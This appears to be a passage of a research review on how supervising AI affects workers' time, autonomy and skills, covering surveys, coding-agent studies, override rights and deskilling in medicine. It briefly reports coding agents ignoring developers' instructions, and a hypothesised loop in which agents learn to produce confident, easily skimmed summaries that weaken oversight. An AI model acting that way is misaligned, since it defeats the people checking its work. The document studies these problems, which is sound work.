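Reading all of the output would take an engineer 424 hours, so 40 hours of nothing but reading would cover less than a tenth of it. The necessary checking could take less than 424 hours, because much of the text may be intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but judging whether code is correct usually takes longer than reading the same number of words.

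By Park's account, Anthropic's engineers also now make 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the company's code) each as in December 2025. If a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each commit, an engineer who went from ten commits a week to 51 would need eight and a half hours of review a week instead of 100 minutes. The study doesn't report actual review times, so reviewers may be working faster, skipping some changes or leaving the work to other agents.

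AI can also make each piece of work longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they expected a task to take. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or documentation, but somebody still had to read them.

Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how much of it the company later deleted or reversed. That is reassuring about the quality of each change, but if the rate stays constant while the number of commits grows fivefold, the number of reversals also grows fivefold, adding to the work of correction. The comparison also misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

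### What workers say about "botsitting"

Outside software, most figures on checking time come from surveys. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so people's estimates of hours saved are weak evidence.

Glean, which sells AI software to employers, popularised the word "botsitting". Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* defines it as giving AI missing context, checking its output, debugging its mistakes, rerunning prompts and cleaning up wrong answers. Workers reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on this, including 2.2 hours supervising output and 2.3 supplying context, so the total covers much more than oversight. Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* reports that the survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026.

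Workers in the survey also said that AI saved them 11 hours a week. Glean divides the time workers spend on AI into 37% botsitting, 36% producing work and 27% learning and building tools. If botsitting takes 6.4 hours a week, producing work takes about 6.2 hours and learning and building tools takes about 4.7. If workers hadn't subtracted any of this time from the 11 hours, subtracting botsitting leaves a saving of 4.6 hours, and subtracting learning and building as well leaves nothing. If they had already subtracted both, they save the full 11 hours.

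Newport reports in *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken* that Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute behind the survey, thinks workers leave out some of the time they spend waiting for agents and switching between AI tools. That would make the 11-hour figure too high.

Glean has a commercial interest in these results, since employers who think their current AI tools need too much supervision are potential customers. Researchers from Notre Dame, Stanford and Berkeley helped produce the report, but its time estimates still depend on workers' memory of how they spent their week. The survey is therefore better evidence that checking and correcting are common than of how many hours they take.

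Other surveys have the same weakness. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 8,989 people for *AI at Work* (2026), and 52% said they saved at least eight hours a week. The survey included only regular users, so it left out people who had given up on AI because it took more effort than it saved.

In another survey by METR (2026), the typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

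### Who spends the time

Often one person saves time by using AI and someone else spends time on its errors. METR's 2025 trial measured the time developers spent on a task before and after a colleague reviewed their work, but not the colleague's time. Developers spent about as long making changes after review whether or not they used AI, which suggests that they weren't sending reviewers noticeably worse code when they used it. However, these were well-known projects with strict standards, and the developers knew that someone would check their work.

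Nearly seven in ten AI users in Glean's survey admitted to passing on AI work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't defend if asked, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Because the question combines three failings, the result doesn't show how many people skipped the review. It also doesn't show how often people passed on such work or how much time the recipients lost as a result.

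Managers were among the most likely to admit sending faulty AI drafts. Employees may be less willing to return such a draft to a manager than to a colleague, and may quietly fix it instead. In BCG's survey, 60% of leaders reported saving at least a day a week, compared with 42% of employees who manage nobody. Leaders may be passing some of the checking to their staff, or they may do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up.

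An employer could find out by asking the senders and recipients of a random sample of AI-assisted documents how long they spent on them. Asking only the senders would repeat the mistake in the worked example, where skipping the check seemed to save 21 minutes. The same problem arises when an AI agent hands work to a person. In Alibaba's technical handovers, the time the AI agent had already spent on a chat saved the worker no time.

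### Will the burden shrink or grow?

Some of this time is spent adjusting to a new tool, and it should fall as people learn how to write prompts and which tasks to give to an AI, and as they reuse instructions they have already written. However, METR's first trial found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with the coding tool most of them used.

Checking is different because it recurs with every output. Total checking time is the number of outputs multiplied by the share that people check and the minutes each check takes. If output grows fivefold, checking time stays the same only if people check a fifth of the share they did before, spend a fifth as long on each check, or combine smaller cuts to both. More reliable AI makes such cuts reasonable for many tasks, but not for those where a rare error would be very expensive.

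People also produce more when each piece of work takes less effort. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they spent only slightly less time on each type of task but produced considerably more. Tasks they would not otherwise have done made up 27% of their work with Claude. An hour spent building and checking a dashboard that nobody would have made by hand adds to the working week rather than saving time, though the dashboard may be well worth it.

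Anthropic's employees have responded by having some agents review others' work and, in one case, by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. This can reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to set up and check the reviewing agents. Part of the doubling in meta-work may therefore be one-off work to build tools that will later save time, and part may be permanent supervision that grows with the number of agents. Two measurements about six months apart aren't enough to show how much of the increase is each.

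The attention that oversight requires doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from speeding up so far. METR spent 11 weeks assessing the company's research in 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

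Much of that evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which a test can often check in seconds. A lawyer reviewing a contract or a claims handler reading a customer's policy seldom has such a test, so more output is more likely to mean more hours of reading or more unread work.

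## How does overseeing AI change a worker's control over the job?

People who supervise AI are often responsible for more output than they have time to read, so it matters how much freedom they have to choose what to check. Method autonomy covers which outputs they check and how closely, timing autonomy covers when they check, and decision autonomy includes whether they overrule the AI.

Moving from doing a task to supervising it can increase one kind of autonomy and reduce another. For example, a claims handler who used to process claims by hand might now supervise an AI agent. The handler loses method autonomy because the agent chooses which documents to read and in what order. Timing autonomy grows if the handler can review the day's proposals at any time before the office closes, but the agent sets the pace if each proposal takes effect after a minute unless someone objects. Decision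 autonomy may grow if the handler can now approve larger claims, or disappear if overruling the agent requires a manager's permission.

Autonomy is only one of the five characteristics in Parker and Knight's SMART model of how work design affects motivation and long-term job satisfaction.

| Characteristic | What it means | How supervising AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Varied work that uses different skills | The worker gets only the hard cases, or repeats one check all day |
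| Mastery | Knowing what the job is, how it fits into the whole and how well one is doing it | The worker sees more of the process, or never learns what a correction did |
| Autonomy | Control over timing, methods and decisions | The worker gains one kind of control and loses another |
| Relations | Contact with colleagues and a sense of helping others | The worker has more time for people, or reads logs about them |
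| Tolerable demands | A manageable load without conflicting roles | The worker does less routine work, or answers for more than anyone could check |

Improving one characteristic of a job can damage another. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe earlier research by Waardenburg on an organisation that automated the handling of simple customer service requests. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support they still gave, but they lost the breather that the simple requests had provided, and the job felt psychologically heavy.

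### What companies have asked workers to do

Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied how more than 20 mostly large, established companies experimented with generative AI between 2023 and 2025. In many of these uses, workers moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. At an insurer the researchers call Epsilon, for example, field staff had searched manuals and regulations themselves to judge the risk of insuring a property. Epsilon wanted AI to gather that information so that staff would only review it.

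Supervising machines can be a good job or a poor one. Armstrong and Shah point out that operators in nuclear power and aerospace usually have interesting, well-paid work, while people who tend automated factory equipment often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. They expect office jobs overseeing AI to vary in a similar way, from tedious review of AI-written text to skilled troubleshooting.

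They also found that workers often had considerable discretion over how they used AI. Another insurer, which they call Lambda, gave its employees a ten-minute tutorial and let them find their own uses for an internal AI tool. But a committee decided which larger projects went ahead, and only about 30 of more than 300 proposals from 2023 went live. Some companies also used software, such as Salesforce, in which AI features ran in the background whether workers wanted them or not, so an employee's discretion could vary from one tool to another.

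Most of this evidence comes from interviews with managers, who may overestimate how much freedom their staff have. The researchers compared the interviews with surveys of workers where they could, but they often didn't speak to the people whose jobs had changed.

### Why checking everything frustrated experts

Experts who start supervising AI may keep doing their old job. Faas and colleagues saw this in four workshops in 2025, each with three people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. An AI had awarded points for 82 answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check its grading however they chose. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, although that left less than 15 seconds per answer.

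Participants found checking the AI's grading inefficient, because it took as much effort as ordinary grading, plus a comparison. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist said. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some also felt that they owed the students a human assessment, and would have given up their free time to finish. Their experience also depended on what they looked for. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience.

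From these discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- Overseers need to understand their role, including what they are responsible for and when they have done enough.
- They need to understand what the AI does well or badly and how it reaches a decision.
- They need to contribute something meaningful, for instance by starting with the cases where the AI is least confident.
- They need contact with other people who do the same work. Some participants also wanted to discuss cases with the AI as if it were a colleague, which could make them too trusting.

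Participants did not always want more control, and some gave up part of their decision autonomy to make their role clearer. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the option to accept or reject each answer. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them, because being able to change a grade drew its members back into grading.

The workshops involved only 12 people, and some of their frustration might have faded with practice, since they had just 20 minutes to get used to an unfamiliar task. The approach they disliked, grading an answer before seeing the AI's score, also lets a worker form an independent judgement. A worker who reads only the answers the AI is unsure about will miss its confident mistakes.

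### Freedom without a visible effect

Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant for three months as part of their job. The tutors worked on a statistics course with 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five of the assistant's conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. They rated the task as high in autonomy and its workload as manageable.

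The tutors found reviewing the AI repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had become tutors to help students, and doubted that reviewing an AI did that. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them affect students, so the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week nine, when they revised its instructions to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

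The tutors also had more freedom than they wanted, because nobody had told them how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Several asked for a common standard so that their judgements would be fair. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't supply this standard, because someone with authority over the assistant has to choose it.

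In week nine the researchers also added five features to the tutors' screen.

| Change | What it let tutors do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose which conversations to review | The task became more stimulating, though still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to other tutors | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on their own reviews | Tutors welcomed it but wanted comments more often |
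| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Tutors had enough control over timing already, but used it to discuss hard cases |
| Student messaging | Write to the student concerned | Tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | See the effect of their earlier comments | The purpose became clearer, but doubts about later comments remained |

Seven of the eight tutors reported more mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no change. But all except one of the tutors rated the task's relations with other people as the same or worse, even though they had praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made tutors notice how little contact with students the task offered.

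The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of use, with no comparison group, so the ratings can't show what the new features caused. The tutors also got contact and variety from their teaching, so someone who reviewed conversations all day might find the same task much worse.

### Developers who supervise agents

Software developers can change an AI agent's instructions whenever they like, which the tutors could not, but many still feel that they have little control over it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

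- Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- They planned the task with the agent and split it into small pieces that they could test separately.
- They could watch the agent work and step in, but rarely did.
- They reviewed the finished code, which was the kind of oversight they talked about most.

The developers therefore had more control before the agent wrote any code than while it was running. Agents sometimes ignored instructions, and one developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another developer used an agent that a different team had set up, and had no say in which AI model it ran on.

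Reviewing the code also gave developers limited control, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something elsewhere. Developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix. If an agent writes 500 lines and needs three rounds of corrections, the developer reads 2,000 lines. The agent's code is also harder for developers to understand than their own. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code.

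Developers used their method autonomy, the freedom to choose how they work, to decide how closely to oversee the agent. One read and approved every line that went into a shared system because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would build on. Many took shortcuts under pressure to move fast. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries or trusted it on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

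Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can follow every step an agent takes. But relying on tests is risky, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the defects that the tests didn't catch.

Some developers protect their control by limiting what they delegate to AI agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work and core business logic for themselves. As agents become able to do longer tasks, developers who keep control this way give up more output.

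In an experiment reported in *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of working directly. They had 20 people, mostly students, do programming tasks with both the assistant GitHub Copilot, which participants already used regularly, and the agent OpenHands, which was new to them. The order was randomized. Participants completed 25% of tasks correctly with the assistant and 60% with the agent. When they succeeded, they spent 25.1 minutes of their own time with the assistant and 12.5 with the agent, but the agent's running time brought its total to 27.9 minutes.

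The agent thus reduced control over method and freed up time. Participants couldn't use that time for anything else during the experiment, and some complained of just sitting there. Outside the laboratory, workers might be able to use it, unless several agents kept interrupting them, as happened to Anthropic's engineers. One participant found the agent, OpenHands, "a little hard to control", and 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. Participants were no more satisfied with the agent than with Copilot, and more of them preferred to keep using Copilot. The participants were beginners using 2025 tools, so the experiment is better evidence that output and workers' sense of control can move in different directions than of how large either effect is today.

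### What a right to override does

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. Participants made forecasts for money and chose between their own judgement and an imperfect statistical model. They chose the model considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. Being allowed to make even small adjustments was enough, and the size of the adjustments allowed made little difference.

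Accuracy improved because the model was better than the participants. If people also accept a poor model more readily when they can adjust it slightly, letting them do so would make their decisions worse. The result also means an employer could win acceptance for an AI system by offering staff token control.

Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong studied when workers should receive the right to override AI. According to HRD's *AI made better with a human touch*, 161 people did a series of online tasks in which they could use an AI tool's output or override it. *Autonomy Is Key To Good Collaboration Between Humans And AI* reports that people who could override the AI early on were more motivated and learned more than those who received the right only after a period of following it. Early control worked particularly well with incentive pay. The researchers believe these participants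 came to understand better how the AI reached its decisions.

Ma concludes in the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) that having the final say early is "critical" to employees' learning. The experiment supports this for short online tasks, but it compared early with late control, so it doesn't show what happens to people who never get control. The finding gives employers a reason not to make new staff follow the AI for months before letting them disagree with it. Beginners will make some bad overrides, so an employer could start them on cases where a mistake does little harm.

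Workers may also override an AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors whose firms had begun to emphasise AI skills. The researchers theorised that auditors who feel weak in these skills see the new emphasis as a threat and defend themselves by discounting good advice that draws on AI. If so, building their confidence might help more than restricting their right to override. Giving the software the final say would probably cause resentment, since workers push back when bots have authority over them, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

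### When deadlines and targets cancel the right

A worker can have full authority to override an AI and no time to use it. Suppose a claims handler has to clear *n* claims an hour. Checking a claim takes one minute, and overriding the AI takes another ten, because the handler has to work out the right sum and write down a reason. The handler then has time for

(60 − n) / 10

overrides an hour. With a target of 30 claims, that is three overrides, or 10% of the claims. With a target of 40 it is two, or 5%, and with a target of 50 it is one, or 2%. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, a handler with a target of 50 meets two or three errors an hour and can correct only one of them, even after noticing them all. Nothing in the office's rules has changed, and each claim still carries an override button.

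Penalties can have the same effect as a lack of time. BlueSky Thinking reports on a study led by a Professor Kremer in which workers who ignored an AI's advice received smaller bonuses even when their own decisions were better. A worker who expects this has a reason to follow advice that looks wrong. Employers can create this penalty without intending to, as Robodebt's managers may have done when they set targets for the number of debt notices. The right also gives workers little control if using it changes nothing, as the statistics tutors feared was true of their comments.

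An employer can check whether workers are able to use their right to override the AI in practice. If they override it less often when the queue is long, even though its error rate stays the same, time pressure is probably causing them to let errors through. Lowering a worker's target to allow for time spent on justified overrides would remove much of that pressure.

Making the AI harder to override may still be useful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to supply a correction with each rejection discouraged needless overrides as well as justified ones. An employer that cares mainly about missed errors should make overriding easy, but one that loses more from needless changes could reasonably ask workers to give a reason for each override.

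### Does more autonomy improve performance?

Workers with more autonomy may perform better because employers trust their best people with more freedom. Comparing free and closely directed workers can't separate this from an effect of autonomy. Research on how people choose to work with AI has a similar problem. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. All were "in the loop", but they worked with the AI in three very different ways, with different implications for their performance and skills. If the consultants chose how to work, the more able ones may have favoured one approach, and telling others to copy it might not help.

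Studies of job satisfaction are also inconclusive. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people found their jobs more satisfying when they kept significant autonomy and remained accountable for their actions. But they also cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when an AI decided which part of the work to delegate to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

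Experiments that varied control directly had mixed results. Adjustable forecasts and early override rights both helped. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, people got more tasks right with OpenHands, which gave them less control, than with Copilot. OpenHands could also do things that Copilot could not, such as running and debugging code by itself, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having less control from the effect of using a more capable tool.

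Discretion can lower accuracy, as it did when Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers departed from a confident AI. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. The managers chose when to overrule the test, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized experiment, but it covers decisions that mattered to the firms.

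Whether an override helps depends largely on the worker having information the AI lacks. Ma gives the example of a bank employee who knows something about a mortgage applicant that isn't in the data. The fact-checkers seldom had such knowledge, and the hiring managers apparently overestimated theirs.

The cases in which discretion did harm all concern decision autonomy, so they don't justify dictating when people check or which outputs they look at first. An employer could test whether those freedoms matter by letting a random half of its claims handlers choose which claims to examine and having software choose for the rest, while keeping the AI and the number of checks the same. If the handlers who chose for themselves caught more errors without raising more false alarms, method autonomy would have improved their work. If they only enjoyed the job more, the freedom to choose could still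 be worth having, because bored overseers may stop paying attention or leave.

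## Does overseeing AI weaken the skill that oversight needs?

A worker who is free to override an AI still has to recognise when it is wrong. People mostly learn to do that by doing the work themselves, which is the part of the job AI takes over.

### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator stood by. The argument has four steps:

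1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine. The operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. The operator gets out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
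3. The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency allows no such preparation.
4. The machine needs rescuing when the process is behaving abnormally, so the operator faces the hardest cases with the least practice.

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had once run them by hand. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least experience.

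Workers lose less practice when the AI passes work to them more often. Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a month, and its AI settles 950 and passes the 50 hardest to a handler. The handler still sees as many difficult claims as before, but fewer ordinary ones to compare them with. If a better AI passes on only one claim a month, the handler gets almost no practice. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice through their normal work.

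### "Intuition rust" in a cancer clinic

Ehsan and colleagues studied an AI tool during its first 12 months of routine use in a five-site North American hospital system. The tool drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients, and specialists review and adjust them. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

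By the hospital's figures, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing what the AI had produced. A senior oncologist reported sensing less often that something was off in a plan, and said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they once had.

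The figures did not show this because they measured the specialists and the AI together. A good plan drafted by the AI scores equally well whether or not anyone examines it. A loss of skill would show only when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

This is good evidence that experienced professionals felt their skills slipping, but it doesn't show how much skill they lost. Most of the evidence is self-reported, the planning exercise was informal, and there was no comparison group. Drafting fewer alternatives could also be a sensible way to save time if the AI's first plan is usually good. The researchers also changed the tool during the year, adding a display of what colleagues had decided in earlier cases and why. Some participants said this display kept them from following the AI blindly.

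### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

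In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined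 without AI were selected purely by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

The results with the AI switched on are another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. A previous randomised trial found that this AI raises detection by about a fifth. If that is right, doctors with undiminished skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of these later patients without AI, which is close to the 22.4% they did find. The fall in detection would then be due to a change in the patients rather than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it, and their data fit either explanation.

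### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

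| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. They seemed to keep some of that improvement afterwards, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the final examinations. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Their data make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but don't rule out a fall of up to about five points. The AI didn't help them while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

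The timing may explain the difference between the two countries. The Norwegian doctors performed their last examinations after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors used to a backup may look less carefully, then recover once they know it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this idea, in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

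A Japanese hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms and tracked its doctors from 2021 to 2023. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues found no decline in the doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, though three more years of experience could account for that.

Even a stable detection rate may hide a problem. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. The researchers reply in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so differences between the patients are a likelier explanation.

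So far there is little evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. One study found a decline, but a change in patients could explain it, and two later studies found no decline.

### Learning a skill with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill in the first place is stronger, because several experiments randomly assigned access to AI. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI did worse on these and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that across the full set of trials, with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among those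 who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

The same review describes two other experiments with similar results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

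In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, those with AI scored 89% on a programming task and those without it scored 69%. On a quiz about the material straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. The gap was about the same two days later, so the AI group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

Other experiments found no harm. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues (2024) also found that AI helped people while they had it but did not change their skill afterwards.

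The studies here in which skill improved are observational. A retrospective study of trainee doctors by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), cited by the Japanese researchers, found that using AI early in training improved their later colonoscopies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined the practice records of competitive programmers. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most programmers, but not among those linked to elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards practice with signs of AI use was associated with better performance without AI. Yao's explanation is that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

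The results most likely differ because people who ask the AI for a hint still have to solve the problem themselves, while those who ask for the answer only have to read it. But people usually chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to an AI that gives only hints or one that gives full solutions.

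For employers, these experiments are most relevant to new staff. They support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation more strongly than the worry that experts will forget what they know.

### Which skills can a workplace afford to lose?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an AI agent produces more than its user can follow, so the user relies on shortcuts, gets less practice in questioning evidence and building knowledge, and becomes worse at judging the agent's work. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals. Tired users who approve anything fluent would then reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight harder.

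Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the loop they describe is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence for mental decline comes from users' own reports and from early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise.

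A stronger objection is that some skills are safe to lose. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly in their heads, and nobody needs them to check a calculator. An employer can reasonably let a skill lapse if the AI's remaining errors would cost less than keeping people in practice, or if someone else can catch those errors. Losing a skill also matters less if work can stop when the AI fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, so that nobody had to rescue the process. An insurance office can suspend payments for a day, but a clinic can't interrupt cancer treatment for long.

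This objection holds only if the employer can tell that the AI is still reliable. Customers soon complain about a wrong sum on an invoice, but a poor radiation plan may go unnoticed for years. Until then, only someone who can recognise a poor plan can protect patients. Outside specialists can do this, unless they have relied on the same tool and lost the same skill.

Doing a task and judging the result are also different skills. A dosimetrist who has become slow at planning may still spot a dangerous plan at once. Most of the experiments tested whether people could do or remember something, so they provide little evidence of how well those people would catch an AI's errors.

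### Practice, first judgments and rotation

The most direct remedy is regular work without AI. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Some workers do this unprompted. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. In the cancer clinic, one participant made one plan a week without AI, and another did a weekly manual session that was logged as quality assurance.

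Nobody in the clinic tested whether this preserved their skill, and the Polish study gives some reason for caution. The doctors in that study still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if their skill did decline, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice may work better when people find out what they missed, which an ordinary examination seldom reveals.

As AI improves, practicing by hand also adds proportionally more time to the work. Suppose a worker has 20 tasks a week that take 100 minutes each by hand. If AI cuts each task to 85 minutes, doing one by hand adds 15 minutes to a 1,700-minute week, or less than 1%. If a better AI cuts each task to 10 minutes, doing one by hand adds 90 minutes to a 200-minute week, or 45%. A manager will find that harder to approve, even though the worker now gets far less practice from the rest of the job.

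A less demanding option is for workers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this mainly because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, but it also gives workers practice. It suits quick judgments, such as a score or a diagnosis, better than long pieces of code. The graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops found that doing it for every case can cancel out the time AI saves, so an employer could ask for it on a random sample. A physicist in the cancer clinic turned it into a game in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan and the closest guess won a coffee. This is flawed as training because it rewards people for matching the AI even when the AI is wrong. Comparing the worker's and the AI's answers with an expert's, or with what eventually happened, would avoid that.

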